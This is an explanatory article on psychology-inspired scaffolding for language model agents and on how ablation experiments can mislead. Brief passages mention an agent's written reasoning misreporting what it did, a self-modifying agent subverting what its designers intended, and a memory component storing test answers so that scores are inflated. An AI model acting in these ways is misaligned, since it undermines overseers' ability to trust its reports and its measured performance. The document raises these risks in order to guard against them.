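# Psychology-inspired scaffolding in language model agents and what ablations show

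## What is psychology-inspired scaffolding?

Psychology-inspired scaffolding is software that surrounds a language model with parts whose names, and sometimes designs, come from theories of the human mind. A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. It keeps nothing from one use to the next, which is why Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, call such models "stateless". To have a model carry out a task with many steps, developers write a second program around it, called the scaffold. The scaffold assembles the text that the model receives (the prompt), carries out the commands that the model writes, stores the results and calls the model again. The model and scaffold together make up a language model agent. However long the agent runs, the scaffold does not change the model's weights, which are the numbers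 set during training.

Many designers base parts of the scaffold on concepts from psychology and the philosophy of mind, such as episodic memory, reflection, beliefs, intentions, self-models and global workspaces. The terms are convenient, but the same term can refer to very different pieces of software. Fan and Lan (2026) point out in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* that a "memory" may be a saved checkpoint, a log of events, a searchable store, the text currently in the prompt or a library of executable skills. A component's label alone is therefore poor evidence of how an agent works.

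### The agent loop

Engineers use the term "agent loop" for the cycle of prompting, acting and storing. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in OpenAI's coding agent as the core logic that connects the user, the model and the model's tools. A tool is any program, such as a web search or a file editor, that the model can call by writing a command.

The loop is easier to follow in a household task than in a coding task. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) simulates a household of 120 rooms, where an agent moves about by typing commands and reads the outcome as text. One of its six task types is to find an object, heat it and put it somewhere. *SGG-ReflAct* (Jung and Jung, 2026) includes a worked example of such a task, "heat some egg and put it in diningtable", in its agent's prompt to show the model what a good run looks like. Before the first move,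 the scaffold calls the model once for a plan of four sub-goals, which here are to find and obtain the egg, heat it, bring it to the dining table and place it there. In the example, the agent opens the fridge and sees lettuce, a mug and a potato. It then tries a countertop, which holds bread, a fork and a saltshaker, and finds an egg on another countertop, which it picks up. The next turn of the loop goes as follows.

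The agent first observes. The simulator returns a sentence reporting that the agent has picked up egg 2 from countertop 3, and the scaffold adds it to the prompt, below the task, the plan and the history so far. This is trivial with one source of information, but an agent with a camera, a large memory and several planners has more text available than the model can usefully read. A global workspace, a small shared store that pieces of information compete to enter, would select what to add at this step.

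The scaffold then searches long-term storage for anything useful about heating. Jung and Jung's agent has no such storage, but the tips in *O3D* (2023) illustrate what a search might return. For the heating task, they tell the agent to go to a microwave first, and then to heat the object directly without opening the door. A semantic memory would hold general rules like these, while an episodic memory would hold the record of a specific earlier kitchen and the egg in it.

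Then the agent plans, meaning that the model writes a sentence or two before it issues a command. In the example, it writes that the first sub-goal is complete, that the agent is at countertop 3 with the egg, and that the microwave comes next. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced this pattern of alternating thoughts and commands. It expanded the agent's set of possible actions from $A$ to $A \cup L$, where $L$ is the set of all possible texts. A thought belongs to $L$, so it changes the text from which the model produces its next step but nothing in the kitchen. Most psychological components are added at the planning stage. The written sentence is a reflection, and the sub-goals look like intentions. A self-model would add a note on how well the agent usually does with microwaves, and a dual-process design would determine whether such a routine move needs deliberation.

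To act, the scaffold extracts the command "go to microwave 1" from the model's answer and sends it to the simulator. Between these two steps, a metacognitive monitor could block a doubtful command. Finally, the scaffold records the command and the simulator's reply (the microwave is closed), and the loop repeats. On the next turn, the agent heats the egg with the door still shut, which the simulator allows. If the whole run had failed, the recording step could include a second kind of reflection, in which the model writes down what went wrong for use in the next attempt.

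Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, put this loop into notation. Let $Q$ be the task, $o_t$ the observation at step $t$ and $M_t$ the whole content of memory at that step. Slightly condensed, their equations are:

$$m_t = R(M_t, o_t, Q), \qquad a_t = \pi(o_t, m_t, Q), \qquad M_{t+1} = E(F(M_t, \phi_t))$$

The retrieval function $R$ returns $m_t$, the part of memory relevant to the current step. The policy $\pi$, which is the model together with its prompt, turns the observation, retrieved memory and task into an action $a_t$. The symbol $\phi_t$ stands for whatever the step produces, such as tool results, plans or self-assessments. $F$ extracts what is worth keeping from it, and $E$ merges that with the existing store, for instance by dropping duplicates. Stored memory reaches the action only through $m_t$, so a store that $R$ never reads, or whose contents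 make no difference to $\pi$, has no effect on the agent.

An agent's action can also succeed when its written reasoning is wrong. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) reproduces a run in which the agent, while at the microwave, writes that the egg is on a countertop and concludes that it can now heat the egg. The simulator accepts the command. A microwave can't heat an egg that is on a countertop elsewhere in the room, so the agent was almost certainly wrong about where the egg was.

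### The borrowed constructs

In 1972, the psychologist Endel Tulving distinguished episodic memory, which holds events a person lived through at a particular time and place, from semantic memory, which holds knowledge without a record of when or where the person learned it. In agents, the episodic store is usually a list or database of past observations and actions, and the semantic store is a collection of facts taken from an outside source such as Wikipedia or from the model's own conclusions. The software often retrieves entries by similarity, converting each one into a list of numbers and returning those closest to the current situation. Generative Agents, a 2023 simulation with language models as its characters, also weighs how recent and how important each event is.

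Metacognition, a term the developmental psychologist John Flavell introduced in the 1970s, means monitoring one's own thinking and using the result to control it. In the agent literature, reflection often means only the monitoring. The model assesses its earlier output or actions in writing, and the scaffold puts that text into a later prompt, but nothing guarantees that the model's behaviour changes. Jung and Jung's agent reflects on every turn, whereas Reflexion, another agent from 2023, reflects after a failed attempt and stores lessons, such as that the kitchen has no dishwasher. An older design called MIDCA goes further. As Fan and Lan describe it, a second cycle inspects the trace of the first, diagnoses the failure and can switch the method of reasoning.

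The belief-desire-intention model, or BDI, comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman's 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*. Bratman argued that an intention is more than a strong desire, because a person who has settled on a plan doesn't reconsider it at every step. Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff later turned the idea into a formal logic and a software architecture. The online guide *Cognitive Architectures* describes the usual mapping to language model agents, in which beliefs are the prompt plus retrieved memory, desires are the goals in the instructions, and intentions are plans in progress and pending tool calls. An agent that intends to heat an egg would ignore a potato it came across, and would drop the plan only for a relevant reason, such as a broken microwave or an egg that is already hot.

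Dual-process theories divide human thought into a fast, automatic kind and a slow, deliberate kind, which Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) made famous as System 1 and System 2. Agents based on these theories handle routine steps with one short model call or a small model, and switch to a larger model or longer reasoning when a command fails, the situation is new or a confidence score is low.

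A self-model is a representation that a system keeps of itself. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger's *Being No One* (2003) builds an account of subjective experience on the idea, but software versions are simpler. The line in the egg example that gives the agent's position and what it is holding is a minimal self-model. More ambitious designs store estimates of the agent's abilities or its past reliability on each type of task.

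Bernard Baars's global workspace theory (1988) explains consciousness by comparing the mind to a theatre. Many specialised processes work in the dark, one wins the spotlight, and its content goes out to all the others. LIDA, a cognitive architecture by Stan Franklin and collaborators, implements this as a program in which coalitions of small processes compete for the workspace. In a language model version, several modules submit short messages, a scoring step selects one, and the scaffold copies it into every module's next prompt. *Cognitive Architectures* likens the model's context window, the text it can read at one time, to the lit stage. The same guide concedes that most agents append everything to the context. This makes the comparison loose, because the contest for entry is central to the theory.

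### CoALA and its ancestors

The field needed a common framework because agents have many parts and researchers don't agree on what to call them. The best-known is CoALA, by Sumers and colleagues, which describes an agent by its memory, its actions and its decision procedure.

CoALA divides memory into four kinds: working, episodic, semantic and procedural. Working memory holds what the current cycle needs and persists from one model call to the next. Episodic and semantic memory are the stores already described. Procedural memory is know-how, stored partly in the model's weights and partly in the scaffold's code. External actions act on the world (going to the microwave), while internal actions involve only memory. Among the internal actions, retrieval reads from long-term memory, learning writes to it, and reasoning reads and writes working memory. In each decision cycle, the agent proposes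 candidate actions, evaluates them, selects one and executes it. Many agents skip evaluation and selection and execute the first action the model proposes.

The scheme shows how existing systems differ in their memory and actions. ReAct can reason and take external actions but has no long-term memory that it can write to. Voyager, which plays the game Minecraft, adds to its procedural memory by writing new skills as code. Generative Agents has both episodic and semantic memory and uses all the types of action.

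Most of this comes from Soar, a cognitive architecture that John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom published in 1987. A cognitive architecture is a program that is also a theory of the fixed mechanisms of thought. Soar runs on productions, which are rules with a condition and an action. Newell and Herbert Simon's textbook example is a thermostat with a rule that turns on the furnace if the temperature is below 70 degrees and the furnace is off. Soar keeps its rules in procedural memory, and it also has semantic and episodic memories. On each cycle, it compares the rules with working memory, ranks the actions they propose and applies the best one. When no rule determines what to do next, Soar reaches an impasse, creates a sub-goal to resolve it, and stores the solution as a new rule.

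Sumers and colleagues justify the transfer with an analogy. A production rewrites one string of symbols into another. A language model that receives a text $X$ extends it to $XY$, and assigns a probability $P(Y \mid X)$ to each possible continuation $Y$, so one can treat it as a production system that draws its rules at random from a learned distribution. If so, the control structures used to direct productions might also direct language models. The analogy is reasonable within limits, and Sumers and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can read a model's billions of weights the way a person can read Soar's rules.

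The debt to ACT-R, John Anderson's architecture at Carnegie Mellon University, is thinner. ACT-R also separates facts from rules, and CoALA's memory types resemble that division, but Sumers and colleagues cite Anderson's work only in passing and leave out its most distinctive mechanism. In ACT-R every memory $i$ has an activation that determines how easily it comes to mind:

$$B_i = \ln\left(\sum_{j=1}^{n} t_j^{-d}\right)$$

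Here $t_j$ is the time since the $j$-th use of the memory and $d$ is the decay rate, about 0.5 in people. A fact used only once, four hours ago, has an activation of $\ln 0.5$, or about −0.69. A second use, an hour ago, raises it to $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.41. Frequent and recent use thus makes a memory easier to retrieve, which doesn't happen in a store that searches by similarity alone.

CoALA is a way of describing agents. The paper includes no experiment testing whether agents that follow its plan perform better than agents that don't, and its influence on vocabulary isn't evidence either way.

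### Why designers borrow, and what they claim

The most common reason for borrowing from psychology is to improve performance. Jung and Jung tied each reflection to the current sub-goal instead of the distant final goal, and success on ALFWorld with a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, rose by 14.9 percentage points to 50.7%. Designers with this motive use psychology as a source of engineering ideas and can discard any part of a theory that does not improve results. They also lose their reason to borrow once a model performs as well without the scaffold. Hu and colleagues observe that training has already moved much of reasoning and tool use into model weights, while other abilities still depend heavily on scaffolds.

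Other researchers want agents that behave like people, for social simulations or for studies of the mind. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Review of Incorporating Psychological Theories in LLMs*, draw on six subfields of psychology and see a growing consensus that psychology is essential for capturing human-like cognition and behaviour. Agents built for this purpose have a different standard of success, since human-like forgetting would be an achievement in a simulated villager but a defect in a kitchen robot.

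A third group hopes that scaffolding will make agents safer, or at least easier to inspect, because an overseer can read the beliefs and plans an agent writes out. Yao and colleagues argued early on that people can inspect a ReAct agent's thoughts and correct the agent mid-task by editing them. But the text may be wrong, as it was when it placed the egg on the countertop and in the microwave at once. More elaborate scaffolds add other risks. Sumers and colleagues warn that an agent with permission to rewrite its own procedures can introduce bugs or subvert what its designers intended.

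The main way to test such hopes is an ablation, an experiment that removes or disables a component and measures the change in results. If the results get worse, the component was contributing something, but the drop alone does not show what.

ReAct is an early example. Yao and colleagues tested it on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. With both thoughts and commands in the prompts, 27.4% of answers were exactly correct. Removing the thoughts lowered this to 25.7%, while removing the commands and their results instead raised it to 29.4%. On ALFWorld, ReAct beat earlier trained agents by 34 percentage points, but *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later attributed the gains to the close resemblance between the examples in the prompt and the test tasks, rather than to the interleaved reasoning.

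Advocates of psychological components make several claims that need separate evidence. One is that the agent completes more tasks with the component than without it. Another is that the component works as the cited theory says, so that an "intention", for example, persists until the right kind of reason overturns it. A reflection step could satisfy the first claim but not the second if any extra text of the same length would have helped as much.

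The last claim is that the component makes the agent better aligned, meaning that its goals and behavior are closer to what its designers and users intend. Neither of the other claims implies this one. For example, an agent that holds to its intentions exactly as Bratman described, and finishes more tasks as a result, will also hold to harmful intentions.

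## What can an ablation show, and how can it mislead?

Reviewers in machine learning often ask authors for ablations. *AblationBench* (Abramovich and Chechik, 2025) found that nearly half of the submissions from 2023 to 2025 to ICLR, a large machine learning conference, had at least one review that mentioned ablations. Of the 230 ablations it collected from published papers, 41% removed a component and 59% modified one.

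### Leave-one-out effects and interactions

A leave-one-out ablation removes one component at a time from the full system. Let $N$ be the full set of components and $s$ the agent's score with a given set. The effect of component $i$ is then

$$\Delta_i = s(N) - s(N \setminus \{i\})$$

or, in words, the score with everything minus the score with everything except $i$. This is what the component adds to an agent that already has all the other parts, which may differ from what it adds on its own. For an agent with two optional components, memory ($M$) and reflection ($R$), the gap between those two quantities is the interaction:

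$$I = s(MR) - s(M) - s(R) + s(\varnothing)$$

The interaction $I$ is the score with both components, minus the score with memory only, minus the score with reflection only, plus the score with neither. If it is zero, the gain from both components together equals the sum of their separate gains. Rearranging gives $\Delta_M = [s(M) - s(\varnothing)] + I$, so the leave-one-out effect of memory is its solo gain plus the interaction. A leave-one-out experiment measures only this sum, because it never runs the agent with both components removed.

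Two invented examples show how much this can matter. The scores are percentages of tasks completed, and no real agent produced them.

| Invented agent | Neither | Memory only | Reflection only | Both | Effect of removing either | Interaction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 40 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | −10 |
| B | 50 | 40 | 40 | 55 | 15 | +25 |

In agent A, removing either component does not lower the score, although each adds 10 points on its own. This could happen if both prevented the same mistake, such as searching a cupboard twice. A designer who removed both components because neither ablation lowered the score would lose 10 points. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) calls the same problem "mutual masking", though it deals with assigning credit to sampled answers, not to scaffolds.

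For Agent B, removing one part at a time overstates the scaffold's value instead. Removing either memory or reflection lowers the score by 15 points, so a table of removals would make both look essential. These two effects add up to 30 points, but the whole scaffold scores only 5 points higher than the bare agent. Perhaps memory alone fills the prompt with stale records and reflection alone produces confident guesses, but when the two are combined, the reflections weed out the stale records.

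The remedy is a factorial ablation, which tests all $2^k$ combinations of $k$ components. The number of combinations doubles with each added component. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) runs a chosen eight of the 16 combinations of its four components. This smaller design keeps each component's average effect separate from the interactions between pairs, but it mixes the pairwise interactions with one another, so it can reveal an interaction without showing which pair caused it. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) ran all 32 combinations of five components.

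Researchers who have tested every combination of components can average each component's contribution over all the orders in which the components could be added. This average is the Shapley value, which *Who's the MVP?* (2025) applies to agent modules. With two components, it is the mean of the solo gain and the leave-one-out effect. Each component of agent A gets 5 points and each component of agent B gets 2.5, and these values add up to the agents' true gains of 10 and 5. But the average of 2.5 doesn't show that either component of agent B lowers the score when added alone, so the full table of scores is still worth reporting.

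### Did the component do anything?

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends removing one component and rerunning the evaluation with the same model, prompt, tasks, token budget and scoring. If several of these have to change together, the result reflects the combined changes and can't be attributed only to the component named in the ablation's label.

An ablation can also mislead if the component never ran. In one of Jarmak's benchmarks, an agent worked on a candidate task for 41 turns without once calling the tool under test. The task had seemed ideal, but it could not reveal anything about the tool because both versions of the agent had in effect received the same treatment. Jarmak recommends logging the component's use on every task and excluding tasks where it was not used, under a rule fixed before anyone looks at the scores.

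A component can also run and make no difference. Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026), in *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*, tested a team of a planner, a critic and an executor, which chose the commands, on 134 tasks in the household simulation ALFWorld. The planner ran 537 times and the critic 163 times, but according to the paper, neither changed the executor's decision. A success rate alone would not have shown that these two components had no effect.

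Memory raises a further difficulty because it can help only when the store holds something relevant. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026) paired individual memories with tasks and found that a memory improved the result in 36.0% of pairings where it was relevant to the answer, against 6.8% of matched control pairings. The score did not change in 84.8% of all 1,157 pairings, so an average over all of them would have obscured the effect. Jarmak advises comparing the agents on tasks for which the store has a relevant record and reporting the result on the full set separately, because how often the store has such a record also matters.

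Jarmak also wants memory experiments to compare at least three versions of the agent. One has the memory system, one has no memory, and one gets the raw record of earlier runs without any summary or distilled lesson. If the raw record works as well as the lessons, past experience helped but writing the lessons did not. The component that writes the memory must never see the correct answers to the test, since it could store them and make any memory system score well.

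### Confounds and their controls

Even when a component runs and affects the agent, removing it usually changes something else as well, most often the amount of computation. A reflection step gives the model more text and another call, and extra attempts raise success even if the psychological idea behind the step contributes nothing. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and attempts are independent, at least one of two succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^2$, which turns 50% into 75%. The gain is smaller in practice because real attempts tend to fail on the same tasks.

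A matched control gives the simpler agent the same budget as the more complex one. Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026), in *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, compared three memory and skill systems with a plain agent that could take 15 steps on a task instead of 10. With the model Gemini 3 Flash on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, the plain agent succeeded 44.8% of the time and used about 74,000 tokens per task. The three systems succeeded 39.3% to 41.0% of the time and used 83,000 to 107,000 tokens per task. Hajimiri and colleagues acknowledge that the match was approximate, because nobody can know in advance how many tokens a web task will take. Their plain agent also received web pages with duplicated text removed, so the extra steps may not account for its whole lead.

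Extra parameters cause a similar problem. Some components, such as a learned retriever or a separate critic model, bring their own trained weights, so adding them makes the system larger as well as better organised. A matched control again helps, here by using the same weights in both conditions. Tu (2026), in *Externalise the Memory*, did this with a simulated robot arm that had to reach a cube. Retrieving lessons and images from past attempts raised success from 15 to 49 out of 100 with no change in weights. Those weights included an adapter, a small set of additional parameters trained for the task, so Tu also gave the same memory to the model without the adapter. It succeeded 48 times, so the adapter probably does not explain the gain from memory.

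Matching budgets does not show whether the content of the added text matters. A placebo control tests this by keeping the text's form and length but replacing its relevant content. For example, if an agent saves notes to files, an experimenter could swap them for notes of the same length from another task. If the success rate fell about as much as it does without notes, most of the benefit would depend on having the right notes.

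Placebos can also mislead, because irrelevant text can do harm. In *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (2026), an agent with a digest of made-up, irrelevant information performed 18% more retrieval than an agent with no digest. Compared only with that placebo, a useless digest would look helpful. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) describes the same problem inside neural networks and distinguishes deleting information from "spoofing" it. A classifier that has lost the information it needs should hedge between two labels, but one that receives information from an input with the other label will be confidently wrong. An ablation with a placebo arm therefore also needs an arm without the component. Irrelevant text doesn't always do harm, though. When *VibeMemBench* (2026) gave coding agents a passage about dumplings and a sleeping cat, their success rate fell by 0.7 to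 3.4 points, which was within the noise. In *SRPO* (2026), mismatched reflections did about as well as none.

Prompt tuning can distort a comparison even when the budgets match. Designers spend weeks adjusting a prompt to suit the full system, then delete a component and test what remains with the same prompt. A re-tuned baseline gives the simpler agent its own prompt tuning. In Dylan and colleagues' experiment, a three-role team with automatically tuned prompts beat an untuned single agent by 11.2 percentage points. Its lead over a single agent with the same tuning budget was 1.5 points, which is indistinguishable from chance, and the team made 1.8 times as many model calls per task. The experiment used one small model with 7 billion parameters, so a team built on a more capable model might do better.

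*Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) takes both precautions. It tunes a single agent for tax cases, then adds tokens to that agent's role description, worked examples and working notes until its prompt budget matches the larger system's. Jarmak adds that papers should report how many configurations developers tried on each side, and that developers should set aside some tasks that they never look at while tuning.

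Removing a component sometimes breaks the program. If the memory store is deleted but the prompt still includes an instruction to follow "the lessons below", the model may waste its turn looking for them. A later module may also need a field that no longer exists. The drop in score then reflects a broken connection rather than the value of memory. Replacing the component with a neutral stand-in in the same format avoids most of these failures, as does using a scaffold designed for swapping modules. *AgentSpec* (Chen, Shen et al., 2026) gives every module fixed input and output types, so that one can be swapped without rewriting the rest. A factorial design helps catch the remaining failures. When an agent does worse with either half of a scaffold alone than with neither, as the invented agent B does, the halves may depend on each other for good reasons, or removing one may have broken the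 program.

The people who build a system nearly always run its ablations too, and they choose which parts to remove, which tasks to use and which results to report. These choices can mislead readers even when the builders are honest. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a set of tests for AI research agents, includes an exercise in which the agent has to search 150 experiment logs for missing ablations and judge whether the gaps amount to cherry-picking.

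Preregistration limits this freedom. Researchers write down their hypotheses, comparisons and statistical tests before they see the results, and they must report the failures too. Tu predicted that the robot would do worse without its adapter. It did not, so Tu followed the registered plan and withdrew the recommendation to train one. But preregistration can't make up for a sample that is too small. Tu also predicted that training a model on the behaviour of an agent with memory would raise success by at least 10 points, and the observed gain was 1 point. With 100 episodes per arm, the test had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a true 10-point gain, so Tu withdrew that claim as well but did not call it refuted.

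### How large is the sampling error?

Many ablations are about the size of Tu's, and chance alone can move their results a long way. Suppose an experimenter runs the full agent on 100 tasks and the ablated agent on 100 others, and each succeeds about half the time. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard formula for the error of such a difference:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n_A} + \frac{p_B(1-p_B)}{n_B}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.25}{100} + \frac{0.25}{100}} \approx 0.071$$

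With 100 tasks per arm and success rates near 50%, the 95% margin of error on the difference between arms is about 14 percentage points. If removing a component lowers success from 55% to 45%, the data are compatible with the component doing slight harm or raising success by more than 20 points. Detecting a true effect of 5 points 80% of the time would take nearly 1,600 tasks per arm.

Running both arms on the same tasks usually narrows the margin. Some tasks are easy for both agents and some are hard for both, and comparing the results task by task removes this shared difficulty. In symbols,

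$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$$

so the variance shrinks whenever the two agents tend to succeed on the same tasks. For results that are either pass or fail, only the tasks on which the agents disagree carry any information about the difference. Two unrelated agents with 50% success would disagree on about 50 tasks out of 100. If the full and ablated agents disagree on only 25, the margin falls from 14 points to about 10.

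*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of a paired difference is typically close to the variance of one model's score, which is half of what independent samples would give. In Wang's example of 164 programming problems and 50% success, a difference has to reach 11 points to be significant without pairing and 8 points with it. Running each problem many times and averaging the results can lower the threshold to between 2 and 4 points. Repetition helps because agents vary from run to run. Jarmak cites an analysis of 60,000 attempted software repairs in which the success rate of a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

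Pairing works only if both arms run the same tasks. In one of Jarmak's planned experiments, one arm altered the code repository before the agent saw it and the other did not, so the arms ran different tasks under the same names.

Testing more components in an ablation raises the chance of a false positive. If five components are useless and each independent test has a 5% false-positive rate, the chance that at least one appears to matter is about 23%. Identifying which component matters most is even harder. *YouRA* (2026) removed four components in turn from an automated research agent and compared the scores over 30 matched pairings of model and task. Every removal lowered the score significantly, even after correction for multiple tests, but no drop was distinguishable from any other, so the results don't support ranking the four components by importance.

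### Other agents, and the theory behind the name

An ablation result holds for the model, tasks and configuration in the experiment. Changing the model can shrink the effect. In *VeriTrace* (2026), on queries that often made the agent reorganise its notes, removing one component lowered the score by 4.6 points with a 27-billion-parameter model and by 1.4 points with a larger one. That comparison used at most 26 queries, so the exact ratio is unreliable. Easy tasks can also hide an effect. When *AURA* (2026) removed parts of an agent that handled routine actions, such as sleeping at home at six in the morning, its scores barely changed. On factual questions, by contrast, the full system scored 0.64 and the plain model 0.07.

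How much a component helps also depends on the agent's other components. Chen and colleagues tested agents on simulated delivery work and replaced a simple memory with a more structured one. The change raised hourly profit from 8.54 to 30.67 when the agent reasoned in the ReAct style, alternating thoughts with commands, but the gains were smaller and less consistent with another style of reasoning.

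Even if removing a component hurts performance across several models and tasks, against a fair baseline and a placebo, the component may not work the way its name implies. Tu's robot has what the paper calls an episodic memory. The benefit of retrieval is large, but each retrieved lesson comes with a picture, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the lesson from that of the picture. The result would look the same whether the memory resembled human recall or was just a good set of hints.

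Testing the cited theory requires a different ablation, which keeps the component and changes only the mechanism the theory describes. For a global workspace, an experimenter could keep the shared store but fill it at random instead of by competition. For a memory based on ACT-R, they could replace the activation formula with similarity search. For an intention in Bratman's sense, they could keep the plan in the prompt but have the agent reconsider it at every step. If the score stays the same in a large enough experiment, the theory's mechanism was probably not the source of the benefit. If the score falls, the mechanism is useful in that piece of software. Neither result shows whether human minds use the mechanism. For example, Baars's theory was about consciousness, so a workspace that doesn't help a kitchen agent is no evidence against it.

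## Does episodic memory improve an agent?

An episodic memory gives an agent access to past events that are no longer in its prompt. It usually helps an agent that would otherwise know nothing of those events, but its benefit is much less certain compared with putting the whole history in the prompt or searching it as plain text. Elaborate memory systems often do no better than either of these methods.

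### How an agent memory works

Many agent memory systems descend from the one in *Generative Agents* (Park, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023), which simulated a village called Smallville with 25 characters. GPT-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, controlled all of them. Their lives soon produced more text than the model could read at once, so the scaffold kept a "memory stream" for each character and retrieved parts of it when needed.

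Each record in the stream is a sentence, such as "The refrigerator is empty", stored with the times when the scaffold wrote it and last retrieved it. When the scaffold writes a record, it asks the model to rate the event's importance from 1 to 10. The model rated cleaning up a room 2 and asking a crush out on a date 8. The scaffold also computes an embedding for each record, a list of numbers that serves as an index for searching by similarity.

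To retrieve, the scaffold scores every record against the current situation:

$$\text{score}_i = \alpha_{\text{rec}}\,\tilde r_i + \alpha_{\text{imp}}\,\tilde p_i + \alpha_{\text{rel}}\,\tilde c_i, \qquad r_i = 0.995^{h_i}$$

Here $h_i$ is the number of game hours since the scaffold last retrieved record $i$, so recency $r_i$ falls by 0.5% per hour. The importance rating is $p_i$, and relevance $c_i$ is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the record and the situation, which rises as their meanings get closer. A tilde marks a value rescaled so that the lowest value among the records becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Park and colleagues set all three weights to 1. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most retrieval-based memories still use this scheme.

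Suppose a friend asks a character about her plans for Valentine's Day, and her stream holds only three records. The figures are invented.

| Record | Hours since retrieval | Importance | Similarity | Recency + importance + relevance, rescaled | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|---:|
| Bought groceries | 1 | 2 | 0.20 | 1.00 + 0.00 + 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Got an invitation to a party | 10 | 6 | 0.70 | 0.75 + 0.57 + 1.00 | 2.32 |
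| Broke up with her partner | 40 | 9 | 0.30 | 0.00 + 1.00 + 0.20 | 1.20 |

The invitation's raw recency is $0.995^{10} \approx 0.951$. Raw recency in the stream ranges from 0.818 to 0.995, so the rescaled value is $(0.951-0.818)/(0.995-0.818) \approx 0.75$. Raw recency decays slowly, falling only to 0.79 after two days, but rescaling always gives 0 to the record with the lowest raw recency and 1 to the record with the highest, so age can count for as much as relevance.

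The scaffold then copies as many of the highest-scoring records into the prompt as will fit. It never deletes a record, so one is forgotten only when others outrank it. Retrieving a record makes it count as recent again, which makes the next retrieval more likely. Newer designs forget more deliberately. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents StateMem, a system that marks a fact as superseded when a newer one replaces it. The old fact stays in the store for auditing but no longer enters the prompt.

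The memory stream also holds conclusions, which Park and colleagues call reflections. The scaffold generates them when the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times per game day. It shows the model the latest 100 records and asks for three questions they could answer. It then retrieves records for each question, has the model write insights that cite those records as evidence, and stores the insights in the stream. For example, one insight was that a character called Klaus Mueller is dedicated to his research. The scaffold retrieves reflections in the same way as other records, and later reflections can build on earlier ones.

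### Believability in Smallville

To test the design, Park and colleagues interviewed the characters at the end of two game days. Some questions needed specific memories ("Who is running for mayor?"), while others called for plans, quick reactions or judgements about other characters. Each of 100 raters watched a replay of one character's life, then ranked five sets of answers from most to least believable. Four sets came from versions of the agent with different access to the stream. Crowdworkers wrote the fifth in character after watching a similar replay. The researchers converted the rankings into scores with TrueSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games.

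| Source of the answers | Believability score |
|---|---:|
| Agent with observations, plans and reflections | 29.89 |
| Agent with observations and plans | 26.88 |
| Agent with observations only | 25.64 |
| Crowdworkers | 22.95 |
| Agent without access to the stream | 21.21 |

Every difference was statistically significant except the one between the two lowest-scoring conditions. Access to observations made the biggest difference, 4.4 points, compared with 3.0 for reflections and 1.2 for plans. These figures depend on the order of removal, because the study removed reflections first, then also plans, then also observations. The ablated agents also answered from a history generated by the full agent. Park and colleagues think the true differences are therefore larger, since an agent without memory would have produced a different history.

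The experiment measured believability, not task success. The questions also partly explain the result, since an agent that can't read its past can't know who is running for mayor. A believable answer can also be false. Isabella, a character with full access to her memories, correctly said that a neighbour was running for office but invented an announcement he would make the next day. Another character, Tom, retrieved his plan to discuss the election at a party but not the conversation in which he had heard about the party, so he wasn't sure it was happening.

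### Memory and an action filter in ScienceWorld

dos Santos and Oliveira (2026), in *Cognitive Extensions for Dual-Process Language Agents*, did measure task success. They used ScienceWorld, a text simulation in which agents carry out elementary science experiments, and started from a copy of SwiftSage, a dual-process agent. A small, fast model proposes actions step by step, and a slower planner takes over when the fast one gets stuck. They added an episodic memory and what they call a self-reflection module, separately and together.

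The memory writes a short record only after an informative step, such as progress towards the goal or an invalid action. It retrieves records when the fast model fails to produce a valid action or when the planner starts work. The self-reflection module compares each proposed action with the currently possible actions, then repairs or drops those that don't match. If the agent remains stuck in a loop, the module can also call a critic model for a short list of corrective actions.

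| Agent | Mean score | Tasks completed | Mean score on long tasks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Baseline | 51.67 | 23.99% | 50.93 |
| With memory | 53.83 | 26.94% | 47.78 |
| With self-reflection module | 64.33 | 41.33% | 61.64 |
| With both | 64.62 | 43.17% | 61.69 |

Memory alone raised the mean score by about 2 points and the completion rate by 3, while the self-reflection module alone raised them by nearly 13 and 17. Each configuration ran on at most 271 episodes. With two independent samples of that size, the margin of error on the difference in completion rate is roughly 7 points, so chance could explain memory's gain but not the module's. Memory's gain also depended on a well-filled store. With a sparser one, the agent scored 51.47, slightly below the baseline.

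dos Santos and Oliveira conclude that memory becomes most useful once the other module has stabilised the agent. This is a factorial ablation, so its numbers can test that claim, and on average they point the other way. Memory was worth 2.2 points on its own and 0.3 points on top of the self-reflection module, an interaction of −1.9. The claim fits long tasks better, since memory alone cost the agent 3 points there and cost nothing once the module was present. On short tasks the pattern reversed, and memory went from adding 8.7 points to subtracting 1.4.

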